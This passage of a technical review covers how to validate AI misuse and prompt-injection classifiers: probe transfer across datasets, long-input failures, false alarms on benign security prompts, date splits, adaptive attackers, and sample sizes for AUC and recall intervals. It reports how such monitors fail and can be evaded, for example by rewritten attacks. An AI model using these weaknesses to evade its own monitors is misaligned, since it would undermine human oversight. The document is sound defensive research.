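| Underlying model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

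Fomin puts the gaps at 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. The four models had nearly identical cross-validation results, so a team choosing by cross-validation could easily have picked the one that transferred worst.

Results also varied widely between datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench when that dataset was held out, but only 43% of those in HarmBench, although both contain direct harmful requests. It flagged 0.4% of the benign prompts in one instruction dataset and 17% of the emails from the Enron archive. The Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which are hidden in tool outputs, while the smallest Qwen probe caught none.

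Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. This affiliation matters most for the paper's comparison of his probes with other companies' guard models. It is less of a concern for the leave-one-dataset-out result, which makes his own probes look worse and which others can check using the public datasets and code.

### Why performance drops on a new dataset

Fomin's first explanation is that the probe can use dataset identity as a shortcut. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. A probe that detects the layout of an Enron email can label it benign without learning anything about attacks, which works until it is given a malicious email from another source. The activations do contain the information needed for this shortcut, since a separate classifier identified the dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time.

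To look for shortcuts, Fomin trained another probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full probe and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after removing dataset $i$ from training, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A retention of 0.2 means the feature loses 80% of its weight when one particular dataset is missing. Fomin counted features with a retention of 0.5 or less as shortcuts. By this definition, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts, though other reasonable cutoffs give between 7 and 28.

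Removing those features should have helped on new datasets if they caused the gap, but the AUC went from 0.867 to 0.866. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets lowered accuracy by 1.75 points overall, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Fomin tried seven remedies, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 points. He therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap, but the experiments don't rule it out, because the sparse autoencoder has 131,072 features and those that remain probably still identify most datasets.

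The single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation, because leaving a dataset out of training also lowered accuracy on five datasets that contain both classes, by 12.5 points compared with cross-validation. But those probes had also trained on the eleven single-class datasets, and may have learned shortcuts there that failed on the held-out prompts. Training only on datasets with both classes would be a cleaner test.

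Part of the drop comes from differences in the scale of the scores. The AUC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 different probes, which can lower it for the reason given in the section on cross-validation errors. The best threshold also ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, F1 on BIPIA, a set of attacks hidden in emails, code and tables, was 17 points below its best value.

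Neither pooling nor thresholds can explain all of the drop in performance. Within BIPIA alone, where one probe scored every prompt, the AUC was only 0.655. On the dataset that Fomin calls jayavibhav, the fixed threshold lowered F1 by less than one point, yet accuracy was 69%. Accuracy was 94.5% on that dataset's official test set when the probe had trained on prompts from the same source.

The datasets also differ in what they count as malicious. One consists of attempts to extract a password, an attack absent from the other datasets in the collection, so holding it out tests whether a probe can detect a kind of misuse it was never trained on. Even datasets on the same subject can use different definitions. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) trained safety probes on one dataset and tested them on others. Detection transferred fairly well but precision was low, which the study attributes mainly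 to different definitions of "harmful". Developers can check for this problem by relabelling a sample of the errors under their own definition. If many of the missed items are not misuse by that definition, leave-one-dataset-out results are too pessimistic for their purposes.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing can also be too optimistic, because some datasets are closely related. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. His collection also contained exact duplicates across datasets. By his count they made up 10.5% of the prompts, and all were benign. Leave-one-dataset-out doesn't remove these duplicates, since a held-out prompt can have a copy in a dataset used for training. Developers should therefore group near-duplicates across all sources before holding any source out.

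*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, October 2026), a follow-up by two researchers at Zenity, avoids some of these problems. It tests whether probes work better if the monitored model first receives a short instruction to classify the input. The study used 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and compared the malicious prompts from each held-out dataset with the same pool of benign prompts. This gives an AUC for every malicious dataset, including those with no benign prompts of their own. Without the added instruction, the AUC for Llama-3.1-8B on held-out datasets ranged from 0.80 to 0.98 and averaged 0.90, still far below the near-perfect cross-validation results in Fomin's first paper.

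Even so, the follow-up doesn't show how much of the original gap came from pooling. David and Fomin warn that scores from different folds have different offsets, which makes the absolute AUCs they report less reliable than the differences between versions of a probe. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping a set of benign prompts out of all training and scoring it with every fold's classifier. Each AUC then compares scores from a single classifier.

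The papers' results on jayavibhav may differ because they used different benign prompts. The Llama probe was only 69% accurate at separating the dataset's attacks from benign prompts in the same dataset. In the follow-up, a similar probe separated those attacks from the shared benign pool with an AUC of 0.95. The attacks may be easier to distinguish from ordinary chat than from harmless prompts that resemble them.

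The follow-up also reports recall at a false positive rate of 1%, which is more relevant to deployment. For Llama without the added instruction, recall averaged 31% and ranged from 5% to 78% across datasets. Adding an instruction that named the classes "malicious" and "benign" raised the average to about 50%. On jayavibhav, recall was 34% even though the AUC was 0.95.

No one has measured how much of the gap comes from shortcuts, differences in definition or score offsets. Whichever is responsible, a classifier's recall may fall when a company applies it to a new source of traffic, but the remedy depends on the cause. A new threshold can correct a score offset, whereas a classifier that relies on the style of its sources needs different training data.

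### Different data for training, threshold and testing

Kramár and colleagues split the data for Google DeepMind's cyber-misuse probes differently. Each prompt appeared in only one of the training, validation and test sets, and the kinds of prompts also differed between sets. The ordinary benign training prompts included traffic from one Google product, while the validation and test ones came from another. The benign validation prompts were unrelated to coding, while the benign test prompts were all about coding. Long inputs and jailbreaks appeared only in the test set.

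They chose each threshold on the validation data by minimising a weighted average of error rates that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Testing a threshold on a different distribution from the one used to choose it is demanding but realistic, since a company has to fix its threshold before next month's traffic arrives.

The long inputs were coding requests combined with whole software repositories. The benign ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Most probes that did reasonably well on short inputs failed badly on these:

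| Probe | Short benign flagged | Short attacks missed | Long benign flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 9.5% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

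The probes fail in opposite ways because they combine evidence across tokens differently. A linear probe of this kind averages the scores of all tokens, and a harmful request of 200 tokens makes up only 0.02% of a 900,000-token prompt. An attention probe takes a weighted average, which can be diluted in the same way. A MultiMax probe uses the highest-scoring tokens, so surrounding text can't dilute a short request, but a longer input gives harmless text more chances to produce a high score. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a probe that used the single highest score would flag 0.5% of harmless 5,000-token prompts and 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

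The rolling attention probe takes the highest average over any ten-token window, which limits both problems. Training an attention probe on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. The rolling probe's result is probably somewhat optimistic, because Kramár and colleagues designed the newer probes to handle long inputs and chose this one after comparing test results. The long prompts were also synthetic, so real ones could cause other errors.

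A test set of short prompts would not have revealed any of this, no matter how the developers split it. Before testing, it makes sense to list the ways deployed traffic could differ from the training data, such as length, language, file format and number of turns, and to collect some examples of each. The examples can be benign if misuse is scarce, since the MultiMax failure was visible in harmless prompts alone.

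### Benign prompts from other sources

Splits matter for benign prompts too, because the false positive rate depends on the prompts' source. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. It kept all paraphrases of an original prompt on the same side of the split. The best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 language model, had an F1 score of 0.988 and an AUC of 0.998 on the ordinary test set and flagged 1.2% of the benign prompts in that set.

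They then tested it on 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, system prompts or similar subjects, and it flagged 38% of them. It flagged 31% of the 872 prompts from public collections and 48% of the 600 that Shire and Kim had written to be difficult. Mislabelled prompts can't explain this, since a check of 200 confirmed that 197 were benign.

A different threshold would not have fixed the problem. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for each of their three trained detectors, with five random seeds. No threshold gave both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of at most 10% on the prompts from public collections. With F1 at 0.95 or higher, DeBERTa-v3's lowest false positive rate averaged 23%. Most of its false alarms in the run they examined scored above 0.9, well above any reasonable threshold. The threshold chosen on validation data also varied widely, from 0.01 to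 0.90 across the five seeds.

Adding hard benign prompts to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on the prompts that Shire and Kim had written, but left many on prompts from public collections. A team that tested only on prompts written in the same way as its new training data would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. The split by source should therefore also cover hard benign prompts, with at least one source kept entirely for testing.

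The false positive rate in deployment depends on how common such prompts are, so the 38% is not an estimate of it. If 1% of the running example's benign traffic resembled the prompts from public collections and the classifier flagged 31% of that 1%, the overall false positive rate would rise from 0.1% to about 0.4%, and precision would fall from 8% to about 2%. A security company's customers might send such prompts far more often than that.

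### Splitting by date

A split by date is a form of prospective validation that trains the classifier on data from before a cutoff and tests it on data from after. A random split would let the classifier train on examples of an attack from June and then get credit for detecting it in May. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which studies jailbreak detection as attacks change, assumes that the mix of prompts and the share of malicious ones can change, while the correct label for any given prompt stays the same. If a company changes its policy partway through, the assumption of fixed labels fails, and the developers have to relabel the older data before comparing periods.

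The cutoff has to apply to labels as well as prompts. Suppose reviewers discover in July that an account misused the system in April. A classifier trained at the end of May could not have used that label, so including it in the training data makes the test too easy. A label assigned in July does belong in the test data if the misuse took place after the cutoff.

Including accounts in the test set that were also active before the cutoff gives a realistic estimate for all traffic, because deployed classifiers also score returning users. Removing those accounts gives an estimate for new users. Reporting both estimates requires no extra training.

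The result from a single cutoff date may depend on one campaign. Developers can instead repeat the test with later cutoffs, for example training on January to March and testing on April, then training on January to April and testing on May. If the 120 events were spread evenly over a year, each month would have only ten, too few for a reliable monthly recall. Recall calculated over all test months together is steadier, and comparing recall in the first month after each cutoff with recall in the third gives a rough idea of how quickly the classifier goes out of date.

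Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a deployed classifier's accuracy can drop without producing any error signal until fresh labels arrive, which may take weeks. Leong tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier sample and raises an alarm if the distribution has changed. The monitor detected 87% of the changes. When it used the latest 100 scores, it detected them about 40 prompts after they began, on average.

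But Leong created most of these changes by switching from benign prompts to mostly harmful ones. Where 1 exchange in 10,000 is misuse, 99% of windows of 100 exchanges contain no misuse, so attackers could change their methods completely without affecting the monitor. The monitor can still detect changes in benign traffic that might raise the false positive rate. To detect a drop in recall, the company needs new labels, including some for unflagged items.

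### Attackers who adapt

All of these splits use misuse people sent before the new classifier was in place. Once it starts blocking them, some will give up and others will change what they send. Let $D_{\text{old}}$ be the misuse in the existing data and $D_f$ the misuse people will send when classifier $f$ is in use. A split can estimate recall on $D_{\text{old}}$, or on a part of it that differs from the rest, but the company needs recall on $D_f$, and no part of the existing data is a sample from $D_f$.

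The size of the error depends on how much misuse comes from users who adapt. If recall is 90% on misuse from users who don't adapt and 20% on misuse from those who do, overall recall is 83% when adapting users account for a tenth of misuse and 55% when they account for half. This average may also understate the danger, because the people who keep trying may have the most harmful plans.

If a classifier caught each attempt with 90% probability, independently of the others, someone who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one past it. Real attempts are not independent, and a company that closes accounts after a few flags can prevent many of them. Recall per exchange can therefore overstate or understate how well the classifier stops a persistent user.

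Fomin states that leave-one-dataset-out testing doesn't measure robustness to adaptive attackers, so a classifier could perform similarly across datasets and still be easy to evade. He cites Nasr and colleagues, who in 2025 got past twelve published defences by adapting their attack to each one. Shire and Kim likewise assume an attacker who gets no feedback from the detector.

Kramár and colleagues included attacks that a language model had rewritten to be harder to recognise. The rolling attention probe missed 42% of these, compared with 9% of the short attacks in their original form. The rewriting model got no feedback from the probe, so this is still a fixed test set, and attackers who could see which attempts failed might evade the probe more often. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

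Testing whether attackers can adapt to a classifier requires people or programs that attack the frozen version and can respond to its decisions. A report of the test should state who took part, how long they had, what feedback they received and how many independent campaigns succeeded. If the attacks fail, that is evidence about attackers with similar skill and time. If the developers retrain the classifier on the successful attacks, they need another round of attacks to test the new version.

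## How many positive cases are needed to estimate AUC

A good split protects an estimate from bias but doesn't make it precise. The precision of an AUC estimate depends almost entirely on the number of positive cases in the test set. The base rate has no effect of its own, and adding more benign items hardly helps once there are plenty.

### Why events limit the precision

Since the AUC is the chance that a random event outscores a random benign item, developers can estimate it by taking each event in turn and finding the share of benign items that score below it. If $U_i$ is this share for event $i$ and there are $n_1$ events, the estimate is the average

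$$\hat A = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1} U_i.$$

Suppose a test has three events, which outscore 99%, 97% and 89% of the benign items. The estimated AUC is 0.95. With 200,000 benign items, each of the three percentages is accurate to within about 0.1 percentage points, so collecting more benign items would barely change the estimate. But adding a fourth event that outscored only 55% of the benign items would lower it to 0.85.

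This calculation doesn't use the base rate. A sample with 100 misuse cases among 1,000 exchanges estimates AUC almost as precisely as one with 100 among a million, although misuse is 1,000 times as common in the smaller sample.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, derived a formula for the variance that is still in wide use. With $n_1$ events, $n_0$ benign items and a true AUC of $A$, it is

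$$\text{Var}(\hat A) = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0},$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random events both outscore the same benign item, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one event outscores two random benign items. When benign items far outnumber events, only the last term matters, and the formula simplifies to

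$$\text{Var}(\hat A) \approx \frac{Q_2 - A^2}{n_1} = \frac{A^2(1-A)}{(1+A)\,n_1}.$$

Suppose the classifier in the running example has an AUC of 0.95. With 120 independent events and 200,000 benign exchanges, the 95% margin of error is 0.0272. Using only 2,000 benign exchanges would raise it to 0.0273.

The table gives the margin of error (half the width of the 95% interval) for several AUC values, and the number of events needed for an interval of a chosen total width. It assumes plentiful benign items and independent events.

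| True AUC | Margin, 30 events | Margin, 100 events | Margin, 1,000 events | Events for a width of 0.1 | Events for a width of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.095 | 0.052 | 0.017 | 110 | 2,730 |
| 0.90 | 0.074 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 66 | 1,640 |
| 0.95 | 0.054 | 0.030 | 0.009 | 36 | 890 |
| 0.99 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 8 | 190 |

Making the interval five times narrower requires 25 times as many events. A team with 36 events can establish that a classifier with an AUC of 0.95 is much better than guessing, but it would need about 890 to report the second decimal place with any confidence. The 8 events in the last row are too few for the formula to be reliable.

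Comparing two classifiers also takes many events. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between AUCs of 0.95 and 0.97, a team would need about 740 events in each of two separate test sets. If both classifiers scored the same events and their results had a correlation of 0.5, about 380 events would be enough.

The formula needs only the AUC and the numbers of positive and negative cases, so readers can use it to calculate a confidence interval for a published result that lacks one. *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, a review of models for heart-valve patients, does this for papers that report an AUC without a usable interval. It doesn't count the spread of results across cross-validation folds as a usable interval.

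The formula treats events as independent. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that it may understate the uncertainty when a patient contributes several lesions, and the same applies when an account contributes several exchanges. The design effect of 2 assumed earlier reduces the running example's 120 events to an effective 60 independent events, which increases the margin from 0.027 to 0.038.

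### When some events are much harder than others

Hanley and McNeil's expressions for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ assume that scores follow exponential distributions. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, derive a formula that assumes normal distributions instead. For rare events and an AUC of 0.95, their formula gives a variance less than half as large as Hanley and McNeil's.

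The variance of the shares $U_i$ can't exceed $A(1-A)$, because each share lies between 0 and 1 and their average is $A$. The variance reaches this maximum when, for example, a classifier ranks 95% of events above every benign item and the other 5% below every benign item. A classifier that recognizes familiar attacks perfectly but misses one new method completely would come close to this maximum.

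| Scores, with an AUC of 0.95 | Margin, 100 events | Events for a width of 0.1 | Events for a width of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curves with equal spread | 0.019 | 15 | 370 |
| Exponential curves (Hanley and McNeil) | 0.030 | 36 | 890 |
| 5% of events below every benign item | 0.043 | 73 | 1,825 |

Hanley and McNeil's formula is therefore a reasonable middle choice for planning. A cautious team could use the last row instead, especially if its events include attack methods absent from the classifier's training data.

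Once developers have the scores, they don't have to assume a shape for their distribution. The method of DeLong and colleagues, which performed best in simulations cited by Pavlou and colleagues, estimates the variance from the scores themselves. When benign items are plentiful, this estimate is the variance of the $U_i$ divided by the number of events. But if a small sample happens to include none of the 5% of events that are very hard, the estimate will be too small, and developers won't be able to tell from the data.

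### Intervals that go past 1

The usual 95% interval for an AUC is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Its upper limit can exceed 1, although an AUC can't. With 30 events, the interval for an AUC of 0.99 runs from 0.965 to 1.015, and the upper limit for an AUC of 0.95 is 1.004. *Modified frailty index versus risk analysis index for 30-day mortality*, a review of surgical risk scores, found two published intervals that crossed 1.

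A common remedy is to calculate the interval on the log-odds scale and convert the limits back. *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM* gives the formula

$$\ln\frac{\hat A}{1-\hat A} \;\pm\; 1.96\,\frac{\text{SE}(\hat A)}{\hat A(1-\hat A)}.$$

With an AUC of 0.99 and 30 events, the standard error is 0.0128. The log-odds are 4.60, with a margin of 2.54, so the limits are 2.06 and 7.13. Converted back to AUC, the interval runs from 0.887 to 0.999. The upper limit is now below 1, but the drop in the lower limit from 0.965 to 0.887 matters more. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*, which deals with the search for drug compounds, gives the example of an AUC of 0.9 from ten active compounds. An interval of two standard errors runs from 0.77 to 1.03 without the log-odds conversion and from about 0.68 to 0.97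 with it.

With more events, the two methods give nearly the same interval. For an AUC of 0.95 and 120 independent events, the ordinary interval is 0.923 to 0.977 and the converted one is 0.915 to 0.971.

Neither method works if every event in the test outscores every benign item, because the estimated AUC is then 1, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and the log-odds are infinite. The true AUC could still be much lower. For example, if 10% of all events scored below every benign item and the rest scored above them all, the true AUC would be 0.90, but a sample of 30 events would include none of the low-scoring events about 4% of the time.

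### Minus and colleagues' simulation

These formulas describe chance variation in the test of one finished classifier. In cross-validation, developers train a new model for each fold, so a shortage of events affects the models as well as the measurement. Minus and colleagues used a large simulation to study whether the AUC becomes unreliable because events are a small share of the data or because there are few of them.

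The study started from 25 million mental health visits in seven health systems and selected one visit for each of 3,081,420 patients. The event was self-harm, fatal or not, within 90 days of the visit, and it followed 0.92% of the selected visits. The 149 predictors included diagnoses, prescriptions and answers to a depression questionnaire. To create a simulated dataset, the researchers drew patients' predictors from this collection with replacement and generated the outcomes from a model fitted to the real data. This preserved the real relationships among the predictors while letting the researchers set the event rate to 0.46%, 0.92% or 1.84%.

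Minus and colleagues trained ordinary logistic regression, ridge regression (logistic regression with a penalty on large weights) and random forest models on training sets of 5,000 to a million records. They estimated each model's AUC by ten-fold cross-validation, then trained the model on the whole training set and scored 1.6 million new records. They repeated this 2,500 times for every combination of event rate, sample size and model, and took the average AUC on the new records as the true value.

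The number of events determined how reliable the estimates were, and the event rate made no separate difference. The bias shrank as events increased, and Minus and colleagues describe it as effectively zero from about 1,837 events. The neighbouring counts in their design were about 920 and 4,600, so this result suggests only roughly that cross-validation needs around one or two thousand events for the bias to disappear.

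The true AUCs follow the same pattern. The table compares samples that have the same number of events but different event rates.

| Events (approximate) | Records | Event rate | True AUC, logistic regression | True AUC, ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 5,000 | 0.92% | 0.571 | 0.813 |
| 46 | 10,000 | 0.46% | 0.565 | 0.823 |
| 92 | 10,000 | 0.92% | 0.669 | 0.819 |
| 92 | 5,000 | 1.84% | 0.656 | 0.807 |
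| 918 | 100,000 | 0.92% | 0.846 | 0.834 |
| 918 | 50,000 | 1.84% | 0.835 | 0.824 |

Doubling the number of events from 46 to 92 raised the AUC of logistic regression by about 0.1, while doubling the number of records without adding events changed it by at most about 0.01.

With 46 events and 149 predictors, ordinary logistic regression really was little better than guessing (AUC 0.571), while ridge regression reached 0.813 and a random forest 0.80. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Minus and colleagues generated the outcomes for each kind of model from a model of the same kind. But with a million records, logistic regression was slightly ahead (0.855 against 0.839), so its poor result with 46 events reflects overfitting rather than a harder task. For a team that trains a probe on a few dozen events, penalizing large weights could affect the AUC far more than the choice of validation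 method.

Overfitting also helps explain the bias. Cross-validation usually underestimates performance slightly, and the underestimate becomes noticeable when a model is still improving quickly with each added event, as logistic regression is at 46 events.

The bias was also small compared with the chance variation. Minus and colleagues built intervals from the spread of the estimates over the 2,500 repetitions, and these contained the true AUC about 95% of the time even in the smallest samples. A large bias would have lowered that percentage. Developers can't build such intervals because they have only one dataset, and the formula-based intervals they can compute are unreliable with few events, as noted earlier.

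Minus and colleagues didn't vary how strongly the predictors were related to the outcome, and they suggest that fewer events might be enough with stronger predictors. Misuse classifiers often have AUCs well above the 0.8 to 0.87 in these simulations, so estimating their AUCs may take fewer events.

### Testing a frozen classifier

The figure of one or two thousand events applies to cross-validation and is not a minimum for testing a frozen classifier. If the test events and benign items are representative and were not used for training or tuning, each event-benign pair has probability $A$ of being in the right order. The estimated AUC is the fraction of pairs in the right order, so it is unbiased even with a single event. A company that tests a purchased classifier on 40 independent events gets a margin of about 0.05 if the true AUC is 0.95.

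Even when an AUC estimate is unbiased, a typical result may not be close to the true value. The earlier example of a classifier that ranks 5% of events below every benign item and the rest above has a true AUC of 0.95. With ten events per test, about 60% of tests contain none of these difficult events and give an AUC of 1. The remaining tests give 0.9 or less, which brings the average down to 0.95 even though most results are too high.

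### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Many researchers argue that the AUC is misleading for rare events and recommend the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under that curve, the AUPRC, is roughly the average of the precision values obtained by setting the threshold at each event's score. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of events in the data.

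In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated classifiers, including one with an AUC of 0.8. At 50% recall, that classifier's precision was about 75% with 1,000 events and 1,000 benign items, and fell to about 25% with 10,000 benign items. The precision-recall curve showed this drop, but the ROC curve did not change.

A second classifier in the simulation also had an AUC of 0.8 but placed more events at the very top of the ranking. The score distributions imply a recall of about 18% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.4% for the first classifier. A company looking for rare misuse could not tell from the AUC that the second classifier would be somewhat useful and the first almost worthless.

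Saito and Rehmsmeier found a similar conflict in real data. They tested programs that search a roundworm's genome for microRNA genes, with 111 true genes among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had a higher AUC than MiRFinder (0.886 against 0.772) but a lower AUPRC (0.054 against 0.106).

This ranking by AUPRC depends on few events. Each of the 111 genes can contribute at most 1/111, or 0.009, to the average precision, so the difference of 0.052 could come from as few as six genes near the top of the list. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that the measured precision-recall curve is an imprecise estimate of the true one when samples are small and events are rare. It also notes that the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves can rank two classifiers differently only if their ROC curves cross.

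*Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting* (Minus, 2023), an earlier thesis on the same simulation project, discusses another objection to the AUC. Adhikari and colleagues had advised against using it as the main measure for rare events, because a model with a high AUC could have very low recall at the threshold with the best accuracy. But when events are rare, that threshold may flag almost nothing, and a lower one could give much higher recall without changing the model's scores.

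Minus and colleagues show by simulation that a low event rate doesn't make AUC estimates unreliable. This doesn't answer Saito and Rehmsmeier's objection that even a precisely measured AUC can hide what matters in use. Minus and colleagues accept that the intended use should determine the choice of measure, and they recommend reporting several.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show exactly how the two areas differ. If $F(t)$ is the false positive rate at threshold $t$, $P(t)$ is the share of all items that score above $t$, and $\pi$ is the base rate, then

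$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[F(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{P(t)}\right],$$

where $t$ is the score of a random event. The AUC gives all false positives equal weight. The AUPRC divides by the share of items flagged, so false positives near the top of the ranking count for much more.

Suppose a million exchanges contain 100 events, and a classifier gives its highest score to a benign exchange and its second highest to an event. Swapping the two raises the precision at that event from 50% to 100% and the AUPRC by 0.005. It raises the AUC by about 0.00000001, the same as swapping any other neighbouring pair that is in the wrong order.

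The AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking, which can harm groups where the event is rarer. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of people had the event. Choosing models by AUPRC favoured the group with more events, and in one version of the simulation it made the ranking worse for the other group. Choosing by AUC improved the ranking for both. Misuse traffic has similar groups. If misuse is much more common in English than in other languages, choosing a classifier by AUPRC could improve detection in English but worsen it in the other languages.

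McDermott and colleagues also searched 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim the AUPRC is better when classes are imbalanced, 167 of them without a citation. They recommend the AUC when missed events are a serious problem, because the threshold will then be low, and the AUPRC when false alarms are a serious problem and fairness between groups isn't a concern. Misuse detection doesn't fit either case well, because missed events can be very harmful, but the base rate is so low that a low threshold would produce more false alarms than a company could handle.

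Like precision, the AUPRC depends on the base rate, so developers who report it should weight the benign items to match deployment and state the base rate they assumed.

### Why the AUC reveals little about strict thresholds

Both axes of the ROC curve run from 0 to 1. The region with a false positive rate below 0.1% is a strip 0.001 wide and at most 1 high, so it contributes at most 0.001 to the AUC. A classifier that catches no misuse in this region can still have an AUC of 0.999.

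An AUC of 0.95 is therefore compatible with any recall from 0% to about 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The earlier figure of 22% holds only if the scores follow normal curves with equal spread. Similarly, the running example's classifier has a recall of 90% at the same false positive rate, but its AUC could be anywhere from about 0.90 to just under 1, depending on how it ranks the 10% of events it misses.

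More events can't solve this problem, because even a perfectly measured AUC wouldn't determine the recall at a strict threshold. The whole strip can contribute at most 0.001 to the AUC, and measuring the AUC to within 0.001 would take about 1,900 independent events, even if the true AUC were 0.999.

An alternative is the partial AUC, which Minus mentions as a way to exclude false positive rates that nobody would use. For a misuse classifier, developers could calculate the area under the ROC curve at false positive rates below 0.1% and divide it by 0.001, which gives the average recall over that range. The partial AUC needs many more benign exchanges than the full AUC. Of the 2,000 that were enough for the full AUC, only two fall in this range, compared with 200 out of 200,000.

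## How many cases are needed at a fixed threshold

Even a perfect AUC doesn't guarantee good recall at the single threshold where a classifier operates. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages on platforms with young users. On English messages about gambling harm, its risk score perfectly separated harmful messages from harmless ones, but the service recommended action on only 85.6% of the harmful ones. Developers therefore must measure recall and the false positive rate at the threshold they will use, and each measurement needs its own sample size.

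### Intervals for recall

At a fixed threshold, the classifier either catches an event or misses it, so recall is the proportion of events caught. The textbook 95% interval for a proportion, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly when events are few or recall is high. For example, the interval runs from 90% to 103% if a classifier catches 29 of 30 events, and has zero width if it catches all 30.

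The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every value of the true recall that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured recall, with the standard error calculated from the true value instead of the measured one. For a measured recall of $\hat R$ on $n$ events, with $z=1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat R + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat R(1-\hat R)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

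For 29 of 30 events, the interval is 83% to 99%. For the running example's 108 of 120, it is 83.3% to 94.2%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the true recall at which a classifier would have a 2.5% chance of catching 108 or more of the 120 events, and its upper limit is the true recall at which it would have a 2.5% chance of catching 108 or fewer. The interval runs from 83.2% to 94.7%, slightly wider than the Wilson interval.

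If events are independent, Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true recall at least 95% of the time, and usually more often. Wilson intervals contain it about 95% of the time on average, but somewhat less often for some values of the true recall. Wilson is better for routine reports and planning. Clopper–Pearson is better when someone will rely on the limit itself, such as a minimum recall in a contract, or when the test has very few misses.

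The 120 events come from 40 accounts. With the effective 60 events assumed earlier, the Wilson interval widens to 80% to 95%. Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Developers should instead calculate Clopper–Pearson from the actual counts and report a second interval that allows for the correlation, for example from a beta-binomial model, in which recall varies between accounts. The Wilson interval with 60 events is a reasonable shortcut because it is already an approximation, but its accuracy depends on the assumed correlation.

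For planning, the textbook formula is accurate enough unless the answer is very small. It gives roughly these numbers of independent events:

| Expected recall | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 250 | 1,540 | 6,150 |
| 90% | 140 | 860 | 3,460 |
| 95% | 73 | 460 | 1,820 |

A design effect of 2 would double the number of cases needed. Few teams have thousands of independent misuse cases, so a recall reported to a tenth of a percentage point is almost always more precise than the data support.

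### Showing that recall is very high

Sometimes a team only needs to show that recall is above some minimum. If a classifier misses a share $p$ of all events, the chance that it catches all $n$ independent events in a test is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the largest miss rate that is still plausible after a test with no misses:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

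By the rule of three, if the classifier had caught all 120 events and they were independent, the team could say with 95% confidence that it misses at most 2.5% of misuse. Showing a recall of at least 99% at the same confidence takes 299 independent events without a miss.

A test can allow a few misses if it has more events. The table gives the number of independent events needed for 95% confidence.

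| Minimum recall to show | No misses | 1 miss | 2 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

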